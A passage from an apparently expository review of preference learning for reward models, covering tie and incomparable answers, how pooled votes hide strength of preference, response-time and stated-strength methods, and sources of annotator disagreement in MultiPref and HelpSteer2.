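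A common shortcut is to count a tie as half a vote for each response. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a personal threshold. Splitting ties this way made the estimates more stable, but it consistently understated the real differences by enough to cancel that benefit. Correcting this bias requires a tie model and extra answers on identical pairs, which show how often people choose "no preference" when there is no difference.

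### A Bradley-Terry model with four answers

Drago and colleagues replace the single score with several, one for each objective the annotator cares about. Their work is about reinforcement learning in general, where the annotator compares sequences of actions, but the model applies equally well to responses. It needs A's lead over B on each objective, which is negative where B is ahead. Let S be the sum of these leads and K their spread, which is the square root of the summed squared deviations from their mean. With two objectives, K is the difference between the two leads divided by √2. Each answer gets a score:

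- A is better: S/2
- B is better: −S/2
- tie: α
- incomparable: γK + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. The constants α and β set how readily the annotator answers "tie" and "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly conflict pushes towards "incomparable". (This α is unrelated to the non-binary mass in the previous section.) With one objective and no option to answer "incomparable", the model becomes Davidson's.

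Suppose the objectives are detail and layout, a point on either counts as 1, and α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. Comparing A = (3, 1) with B = (1, 3) gives leads of (2, −2). Their sum is 0 and their spread is 2.83, so the four scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.41. The table shows the resulting probabilities and those for four other cases.

| A's leads (detail, layout) | A is better | B is better | Tie | Incomparable |
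|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (2, −2) | 12.9% | 12.9% | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| (2, −1.8) | 14.8% | 12.1% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| (2, 2) | 72.6% | 1.3% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| (2, 0) | 40.2% | 5.4% | 24.4% | 30.0% |

A tie is the most likely answer when the responses are equal on both objectives, and "incomparable" is the most likely when each response has a large lead on a different objective. The third row shows the small-improvement test, where raising A's layout to 1.2 hardly changes the answers. But a tie is also the most likely answer when the conflict is smaller, as with leads of (0.5, −0.5).

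In the last row, A is better on detail and equal on layout, so there is no conflict, yet the annotator answers "incomparable" 30% of the time. This happens because the spread measures how unequal the leads are, whether or not they have opposite signs. If γ were above 0.71, "incomparable" would be more likely here than "A is better". Drago and colleagues show that with two or three objectives, a suitable γ can prevent this and still make "incomparable" the most likely answer when conflict is strong, but no γ can do both with four or more.

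### Why training gets harder

Drago and colleagues set several conditions for any model with four answers. If A is far ahead on every objective, "A is better" must be the most likely answer, and likewise for B. If the responses are equal on every objective, a tie must be most likely. If A is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the rest, "incomparable" must be most likely. Their own model satisfies these conditions if α is positive, β is at most 0, and γ exceeds a minimum that is 0 for two objectives and about 0.31 for three.

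They then prove that no such model with two or more objectives can have a convex loss. The loss for an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, as in ordinary reward modelling. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity is useful because any low point that training reaches is the lowest possible. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the lead.

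The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the loss is convex for all four answers. It uses leads of (x, −x), where x runs from far below zero to far above it.

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability is above 25% and its loss is finite. A convex curve that slopes anywhere rises without limit in at least one direction. This loss must therefore be flat, and "incomparable" has the same probability at every x. At x = 0 a tie is likelier, so that probability is below 50%.
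2. A tie is likelier than "incomparable" at x = 0 and less likely at the ends, so the loss for a tie rises towards both ends. A convex curve that has started to rise keeps rising without limit, so the probability of a tie falls to zero at both ends.
3. "A is better" and "B is better" therefore share more than 50% at each end. Neither can take all of it, since each must stay less likely than "incomparable". Both keep a positive probability at both ends, so by the argument in step 1 their losses are flat too.
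4. With three probabilities constant, the fourth must be constant as well. The probability of a tie is zero at the ends and so zero everywhere, including x = 0, where a tie was supposed to be the likeliest answer.

As a result, training may stop at a solution that is not the best fit. Drago and colleagues bound the error, and part of the bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but an efficient procedure for three is an open question. The result matters less for a neural-network reward model, because its loss is already not convex in the network's parameters.

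### What the four answers reveal about the objectives

Even a perfect fit may not determine the objectives. Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons vary enough. Under these conditions, the answers determine α, β and the sum of the objectives. If there is only one objective, that sum is the objective itself. If there are two, the answers also determine how they differ, but not which is which or the scale of the difference. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict exactly the same answers.

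The unknown scale makes it harder to tell indifference from opposition. Suppose an extra heading adds 1 to one objective and takes 0.2 from the other, an average effect of 0.4. Halving the gap between the objectives for every feature and doubling γ leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The heading's effects become 0.7 and 0.1, so a feature that lowers one objective appears to raise both. To rule this out, the developer needs to know γ or ask a different kind of question. Drago and colleagues point out that comparisons under a stated weighting of the objectives would supply the missing information but would require more of the annotator.

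Their only experiment is a simulation. In each of ten runs, an artificial annotator that followed the model compared 5,000 pairs of routes an agent took around a grid of 25 cells. The researchers gave the learner the true value of γ. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learner recovered both closely. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, the estimates mixed the objectives, and part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two. These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that people answer as the model predicts.

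### Conflict in one person and disagreement between two

The developer also has to know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable when the developer can name the criteria and explain them to the annotator, as with speed and safety in driving. It is less reasonable for open-ended responses, where annotators may weigh a dozen qualities. The developer could estimate the number of objectives by testing which number best predicts new answers, but finding the smallest number that exactly fits a given set of comparisons is computationally intractable in general.

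People may also answer "incomparable" for other reasons. Drago and colleagues mention missing information and ambiguous requests, but their model leaves both out. An annotator paid by the comparison could also use the answer to avoid a difficult judgment. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's identical pairs would also help detect misuse of the label, because two copies of one response cannot be in conflict. An annotator who often calls them incomparable is either misunderstanding the label or saving effort. This check won't catch someone who recognises the copies and takes shortcuts only on long or difficult pairs.

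An annotator who honestly answers "incomparable" reports a conflict among their own preferences. Annotators 1 and 2 from the first section each have a clear favourite, whether annotator 2 cares about layout (case 1) or dislikes detail (case 2). Neither would choose "incomparable" or abstain, so offering these options does not help distinguish the two cases.

Judging A and B incomparable can suggest where a better response might exist. The torn annotator, whose weights run from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), gives C = (3, 3) a total of 3 under every weighting, which beats both A and B. But an annotator who is unsure whether detail is good or bad could also call A and B incomparable. If that annotator's weights run from (0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0), C ties with A and is incomparable with B. Asking both annotators to compare C with B would tell them apart, because the torn annotator would prefer C and the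 unsure one would call the pair incomparable.

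## What happens to strength of preference when votes are pooled?

A reward model normally learns from many annotators' pooled votes, and each vote counts the same whether the annotator prefers the winner slightly or strongly. Suppose 70% of annotators score response A 0.82 higher than response B, and the other 30% score B 3 higher than A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 69% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time, so A gets half the votes, even though B's average score is 0.33 higher. If the two groups swap favourites, the votes still split 50:50, but A's average score is now 0.33 higher. The votes alone therefore can't determine which response has the higher average score.

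Strength of preference matters when a developer looks for a response that suits both sides, because annotators who barely prefer A lose little if they get something else.

### What a pooled score measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited and that annotators compare every pair equally often.

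The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Training stops when no change to any score would improve the predictions, and at that point every response a satisfies

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of the share of votes for a over b.

The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual win rate. Of two responses, the one with the higher score has the higher predicted win rate, so it also has the higher actual win rate.

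Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators vote without noise, each person's contribution to a response's Borda count is the response's percentile in that person's own ranking. A person's favourite therefore receives the same contribution whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on all the users' votes learns to score those answers higher, although the few who need the grant would gain far more from hearing about it than the others would lose.

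Borda count and average utility (the mean of the annotators' own scores) give the same ranking if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, as simple random error might. Differences in taste are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a dislike of detail affects long responses more than short ones. Even if the majority prefers the response with higher average utility on every pair, the Borda ranking can still differ from the ranking by average utility. Ignoring strength of preference isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

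Pooling can shrink the differences between responses even when it ranks them correctly. In case 1 of the earlier example, response C leads A by 0.2 for annotator 1 and by 2 for annotator 2, an average of 1.1. Annotator 1 picks C over A 55% of the time and annotator 2 does so 88% of the time, so in a population split equally between the two types, C gets about 72% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model turns that share into a lead of 0.92, which is smaller than the average lead of 1.1.

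Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted vote shares, over the pairs that annotators compared. This holds even when annotators compared some pairs more often than others. The divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero when the two match. If no set of scores reproduces every vote share, training finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence.

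The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly only if each response has a single positive strength h, such that the odds of a beating b are always h(a)/h(b). Drawing the winning and losing responses independently for each prompt is one way to guarantee this. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the winners to its probability among the losers. The model may not fit if the winner and loser are strongly dependent, as when somebody writes the winner by editing the loser. Pooling votes from people with different tastes can also break the fit, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model.

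If a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the vote shares exactly, collecting more comparisons will not fix that. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of vote shares. The same Bradley-Terry scores fit both sets best, but they fit only one exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to these best-fitting scores in both settings, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07. But the predicted vote shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where an exact fit was possible and 6.6 where it was not.

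### The summary that nobody strongly wants

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a mediocre response wins. Three equally common types of user choose between a short, a medium and a long summary. The first type strongly favours long summaries, the second strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium. The table shows each type's scores and the win rates they imply when every pair is equally common.

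| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average but the highest Borda count, so a model trained on the pooled votes ranks it first. Its advantage is tiny here because noise makes the votes nearly even. Without noise, medium would beat either alternative by two votes to one.

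A developer might still want the medium summary, since it leaves nobody with a score of 0. Shirali and colleagues reply that a developer cannot use votes to justify choosing the response with the highest minimum score. Adding 5 to every score of the first and third types would change no votes, but it would make the second type always the worst off and give the short summary the highest minimum. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of the types' scores gives the same ranking whatever constants are added, and they see no general reason to weight people unequally. They accept that the choice is a social question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

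Their proof covers rules that use only the scores of the response being evaluated. Chidambaram and colleagues train a single model to minimise the largest regret of any type. If regret is how far a response falls short of a type's favourite, adding a constant to all of that type's scores doesn't change it. The largest regret is then 3 for medium and 4 for short or long, so medium is the best single choice. Tossing a coin between short and long is better still, because no type's expected regret exceeds 2.

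The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives annotators happen to see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of annotators disagree about the first two of three responses. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second has a higher Borda count than the first. At 4%, the first has the higher count. The order changes even though every annotator's preferences stay the same, and collecting more votes would not remove this dependence on sampling.

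To see whether this could matter with realistic preferences, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer had the highest Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score. These comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so they show that such reversals are plausible but not how often they happen in votes on chatbot responses.

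The 50:50 example at the start of this section is one case of a general result. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous votes cannot determine the ranking by average score when there are at least two types of annotator and votes depend continuously on scores. The votes also cannot determine how much the leads vary between types, at least for methods that fit a model by minimising an average loss, as most machine learning does.

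### A range of scores for each response

If one score hides disagreement, a reward model could predict a range instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects votes but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions he or she followed, or random error. Their distributional models give each response a distribution of scores to reflect it. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and sets

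P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's. The other version spreads probability over a fixed grid of possible scores.

They tested the models on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Training on both sets of votes without labelling them created a known hidden context. In the normal version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness votes alone and 77% for harmlessness votes alone, but only 53% for the two combined, a drop that indicated the hidden context.

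The predicted ranges also helped reduce how often harmful answers were ranked above safe ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the first percentile of the grid version's distribution, which penalises wide ranges, cut this to 13.4%. Without the penalty, the grid version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with or without the penalty, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

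A wide distribution means the votes on a response are hard to predict from its text. The cause could be opposed tastes, different instructions or annotators who waver. Because the models learn from anonymous votes, they cannot distinguish a divided population from one whose members choose at random. The widths would be the same in both cases of the earlier example if annotators had compared only A and B.

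These models also draw the scores of A and B separately, so they do not represent whether the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a distribution over reward functions, each of which scores every response. This distribution can represent such links, but the method also does not use annotator identities, so it could not distinguish Oh and Shah's two populations, whose votes match on every pair.

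### Two votes from one person

Knowing that two votes came from the same person allows an approximate correction. The Bradley-Terry model effectively replaces the annotators' different leads by a single lead. Shirali and colleagues add the next term that matters in a Taylor expansion. If A's average lead is m and the leads have variance V across annotators, then

share of votes for A ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

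where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the opening example m is −0.33, so σ(m) predicts that A gets 42% of the votes. The variance is 3.06, and the correction raises the prediction to 48%, much closer to the actual 50%.

To estimate V, they train a second model to predict the joint probabilities of two votes from the same person. The votes may concern different prompts, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice, but the model must then generalise to the case where both votes are on the same pair. Its predictions for that case give the variance of annotators' voting rates, which is a quarter of the lasting disagreement τ. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function at m converts it into a variance of leads.

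The conversion is approximate. In the opening example it gives 1.5 instead of 3.06, so the corrected prediction reaches only 45%. Their simulation of DPO arranged 40 possible responses in a circle and included three types of user with different favourites. DPO ranked the middle type's favourite highest, although the average score was highest near the other two types' favourites. The correction moved the model towards those two, and a correction stronger than the theory prescribes moved the model further, which the error in the conversion may help explain.

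### Why an exact method discards disagreement

A developer could collect much more and ask every type of annotator about every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that this makes exact training possible without a reward model, using only the pairs on which all types agree. If one annotator gives A a lead of d, the odds of a vote for A are e^d. With n independent annotators the odds multiply, so

chance that all choose A / chance that all choose B = e^(n × average lead).

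The unanimous votes therefore reveal the average lead. DPO recovers the policy that is best for the average score if it trains on these votes alone and multiplies its predicted lead by n.

In the earlier example, one of annotators 1 and 2 always has a lead of 1.8 for A and the other has the same lead for B. They agree on only 24% of occasions, half the time on A and half on B, so the method correctly gives an average lead of zero, but it discards the 76% of occasions on which they disagree.

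Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, any loss function that reliably finds the best policy must discard every sample with disagreement. The proof covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to them. With many types, hardly any samples are unanimous, so almost all the data is discarded. A developer can use all the votes by training a reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabeling the data with the average, but this requires learning and storing several reward models.

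In their largest experiment, Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on versions of HH-RLHF with three types of simulated voters, who preferred long, medium or short texts. With anonymous votes, the reward model agreed with the true average score on 89.6% of test pairs, and the language model trained by DPO agreed on 67.4%. Training on unanimous votes raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%.

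The experiment did not account for the extra votes needed when voters disagreed. For every pair, the researchers resampled votes from all three types until the votes agreed, so they kept every pair. With human annotators, this would mean repeating the question many times for the pairs that divide people most. The voters also had preferences only about length, which makes the average score much simpler than it would be for real people.

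### How response time carries strength

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which an annotator accumulates evidence about two responses until there is enough to decide. Write the accumulated evidence at time t as

v · t + random noise.

The drift v is the annotator's underlying preference for A over B, and is negative when the annotator prefers B. The annotator chooses A when the total reaches b and B when it reaches −b. A more cautious annotator has a higher threshold b.

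If we ignore the time, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, with a lead of 2bv. The average time is b · tanh(bv)/v, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, or b² if the annotator has no preference. With b = 1 in the opening example, the 30% who strongly prefer B take 0.60 units of time on average, and the 70% who mildly prefer A take 0.95, so votes for B average 0.75 units and votes for A average 0.94. The votes divide evenly, but we can tell from the faster votes for B that its supporters care more. If the groups swapped favourites, votes for A would be faster.

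*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the average drift. Each vote counts as +1 for A or −1 for B, multiplied by a weight that depends on the response time. With b = 1, the weight is 3.0 for a vote after 0.25 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5, 0.16 after 1 and 0.004 after 2.

The weights work because, in the drift-diffusion model, the choice and the time taken to make it are independent for an annotator with a given drift v. The choice averages tanh(bv), and the weight function is designed to average v/tanh(bv), so the product of choice and weight averages exactly v. Averaging over annotators then gives the average drift, however tastes are distributed and even if each person votes only once. Dividing the average choice by the average time would give v/b for one annotator, but this fails for a group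 with different drifts. In the opening example, the average choice is 0, so the ratio would also be 0.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that learns from examples in its prompt cannot adapt to every new set of reward parameters from votes alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. Its method combines data from several annotators who share the same parameters, whereas Echenique and colleagues allow every annotator to differ.

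The threshold is usually unknown, so Echenique and colleagues estimate it from how rare very fast answers are. That rarity depends mainly on the threshold and very little on the drift. If responses have known attributes and the compared pairs vary enough, an ordinary regression of the weighted votes on the attribute differences gives the population's average attribute weights.

In simulations with thresholds and tastes that followed the model, the error of the response-time method kept shrinking as votes accumulated. The error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped shrinking, even though the researchers gave it the true threshold. They then used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of separate Bradley-Terry estimates for each person. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time method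 reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an angle of about 3.6 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for pooled votes (about 6.5 degrees). The improvement was small, and the task had only two attributes and options that take seconds to read.

### Cautious annotators and long responses

The method assumes that all annotators share the same threshold. Comparing strength between people depends on this assumption, because an annotator may vote quickly out of haste instead of conviction. Echenique and colleagues prove that when thresholds differ, their estimate converges to the lowest one in the population. Suppose a few hasty annotators have a threshold of 0.5 and the rest have a threshold of 1. The method would use 0.5 for everyone, and a vote after 0.8 units of time, a normal pace for the others, would count for almost nothing. Estimating a separate threshold for each known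 group, such as annotators using the same interface, helps only if thresholds are similar within the group.

Reading time is another difficulty, because a fixed reading time before each decision makes the basic threshold estimate grow without limit as data accumulate. Echenique and colleagues correct the estimate for this case but leave reading times that vary randomly or between people for future work. For responses that take longer to read and compare, they suggest adding an attribute to the regression. This treats length as changing the preference itself, so it may not separate slow reading from a dislike of long responses.

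*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these assumptions by using only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons. For example, it ranks one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the winner a larger lead when the vote was faster. Each lead must also rank above a fixed score of 0, which teaches the model which response won. With one comparison in the group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In simulations where annotators had different speeds, it matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data.

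Using response time to infer strength of preference did not work in MultiPref, a dataset of votes on chatbot responses from 227 crowdworkers. A likely reason is that annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and write justifications, so the recorded time included much more than the decision. A developer who wants to use response time would need to record when the annotator chooses, before asking any further questions.

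### Asking how strong a preference is

A more direct way to learn about strength is to ask people how strong their preferences are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some evidence that the answers are informative. In its three-day retest, participants chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but only about 1.4 times its standard error.

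Labels such as "much" and "slightly" still leave strength vague. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They are concerned with trade-offs between prompts. A response that corrects a spelling mistake and one that corrects a medical error might both win nearly every vote, yet the medical correction matters far more. They prove that no training method using only the direction of preferences can always find the best available model, even for a single person. Fitting differences in scores to the stated amounts finds it if every pair has a payment.

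Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments, and annotators reported that naming a hypothetical payment took 6% to 10% longer than voting alone. On new pairs, a model trained on the payment amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on votes. The comparison favours the first model because it had trained on the quantity being predicted, but it does show that the amounts contained more than noise. Whitfill and Slocum also propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation to make annotators comparable. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but also any real differences in how much they care overall.

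Kaufmann and colleagues compared stated strength with agreement among the four annotators who judged each MultiPref pair. Using agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. Using the "slight" and "clear" labels raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

For split pairs, however, agreement is a misleading measure of how strong the preferences are. Annotators 1 and 2 both have a lead of 1.8, but they usually disagree, so the method would treat the preference between A and B as weak. Agreement measures how one-sided the votes are. A better score on a benchmark with one correct answer per question is not evidence that the model has learned how much each side cares.

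### What strength leaves out

Anonymous pairwise votes cannot distinguish a population with perfectly opposed weights on every attribute from one that is indifferent to everything, but information about strength can. If the drift-diffusion model holds and thresholds are equal, opposed annotators decide faster than indifferent ones. Stated strength would also separate the two populations, since opposed annotators would report clear preferences and indifferent ones would not.

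Even with response times, the average weight doesn't distinguish opposition from indifference. If half the annotators were like annotator 1 in case 2 and half were like annotator 2, the regression on response times would correctly report an average weight on detail of 0.05. A population that hardly cares about detail could have the same average.

Strength also doesn't show whether annotator 2 chose B for its layout (case 1) or because they dislike detail (case 2), since B leads A by 1.8 in both cases. Their response times have the same distribution, and they would call B "much better" equally often and offer the same amount to get it.

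Comparing B with C, which has both detail and good layout, would again distinguish the two cases. With b = 1, annotator 2 would take about 1 unit of time in case 1, where C leads by only 0.2, and about 0.8 units in case 2, where B leads by 1.8. A fast vote for B would suggest that the annotator dislikes detail, because B and C differ only in detail.

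## How much disagreement in real preference datasets is more than noise?

A vote between B and C is informative only if the annotator would vote the same way again. Most public datasets contain one vote per pair or only the majority's choice, so they can't be used to check this, or even to count the pairs on which annotators disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* published the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted a sample of the split pairs by apparent cause.

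### Two datasets with several judgments per pair

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations. Four annotators judged each pair, and each either declared a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. Each annotator judged about 200 pairs on average.

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators scored responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart. The dataset has no direct comparisons, so *Diverging Preferences* derives each annotator's vote from the difference between the helpfulness scores they gave the two responses. A difference of 1 counts as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

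The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on helpfulness with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final data. Part of the rise came from clearer guidelines, such as how to score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear, so some of the early disagreement was probably about the rules of the task.

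The rest of the rise came from selection. The company that supplied the annotators removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. When five people had scored a response, only the three closest annotations were kept. Wang and colleagues then dropped the roughly 10% of samples that still had large differences. In total, about half of all annotations were removed. Keeping the three closest of five can produce agreement from pure noise, because if five people vote by tossing coins, at least three always match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators can also reflect individual preferences.

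*Diverging Preferences* restores the excluded annotations, which gives about 12,000 pairs. It counts a pair as split if annotators chose different winners and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are split.

MultiPref's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean its annotators were more divided, because a fourth annotator adds another chance for disagreement. If every annotator had the same favourite and picked it 90% of the time, a group of four would disagree on 34% of pairs and a group of three on 27%. Some splits are severe, though. In the held-out test data, annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs.

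### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset. To test the list, three of them labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, choosing one or more causes per pair. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers therefore often, but far from always, agreed on why a pair was split.

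The table lists how often each cause appeared. The last column is inferred from the type of difference, because *Diverging Preferences* did not test third responses.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could a third response please both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Often, by covering both readings |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | Not if one side dislikes detail |
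| Format | 20% | 32% | Sometimes |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Hard to predict |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% | Sometimes |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Rarely |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Often, if the task is possible |
| One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Rarely |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Sometimes |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Usually, by correcting them |

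Underspecified prompts are the most promising case. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described what a server like that does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A response that did both, or asked which the user wanted, might suit annotators who had read the prompt differently.

Disagreements caused by errors in the responses should also be fairly easy to resolve. If one annotator prefers a well-written answer and the other rejects it because of a factual mistake, correcting the mistake improves the answer for the second annotator without making it worse for the first. Sometimes both responses are wrong. For example, when a prompt asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, one response named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, neither of which finds generators by itself.

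Disagreements over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it look much more like opposition. An annotator who favors refusal objects to the very answer that the other annotator wants, and a partial answer could leave both dissatisfied.

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement, and it is hard to classify as indifference or opposition. For a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. An annotator who chose the short response because it got to the point might accept a longer one that began with the conclusion. Disagreements about format are hard to classify for a similar reason. An annotator who prefers headings to a numbered list may dislike lists or may only want a clearer structure.

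Unclear prompts and errors together affect at most 34% of split pairs in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2, and fewer if some pairs have both. The percentages for all causes add up to about 160 in each dataset, so many pairs have more than one cause. Fixing the prompts and errors would therefore not always remove the disagreement.

*Diverging Preferences* concludes from these labels that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The labels don't fully support this, because no category covers votes that the same annotator would have cast differently on another day. The category for errors covers only mistakes in the responses that annotators missed or weighed differently. Almost any two responses differ in length, format or style, so a researcher can find a plausible cause even for a split that arose by chance. A useful control would mix in pairs on which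 annotators agreed, hide the votes, and check whether the researchers name the same causes just as often.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes pairs whose responses are paraphrases of each other, a category that the ten causes leave out. Annotators put 26 of 150 pairs from six datasets in this category. A split over two paraphrases is more likely to be noise than opposition. Of the 150 prompts, 106 allowed several correct answers. On these, a reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with annotators' estimates of how ten people would vote, compared with 0.80 on prompts with only one correct answer.

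### Split pairs do not look like close calls

*Diverging Preferences* also tested whether reward models' scores reflect a split among annotators. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on either the majority's choice or every annotator's vote. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
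|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Mostly ties | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models favoured one response almost as strongly on split pairs as on agreed pairs, and on MultiPref sometimes more strongly. A model that predicted vote shares well would give probabilities closer to 50% on split pairs. Training on all the votes lowered the models' confidence on all pairs, not only those where annotators disagreed.

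The researchers then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version is similar to the normal-distribution model of Siththaranjan and colleagues but also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. If the scores drawn for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model counts the pair as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the share of annotators who chose it. The model flags a pair as split when the two average scores are close and the distributions are wide.

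Another version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags responses likely to receive both a 1 and a 5.

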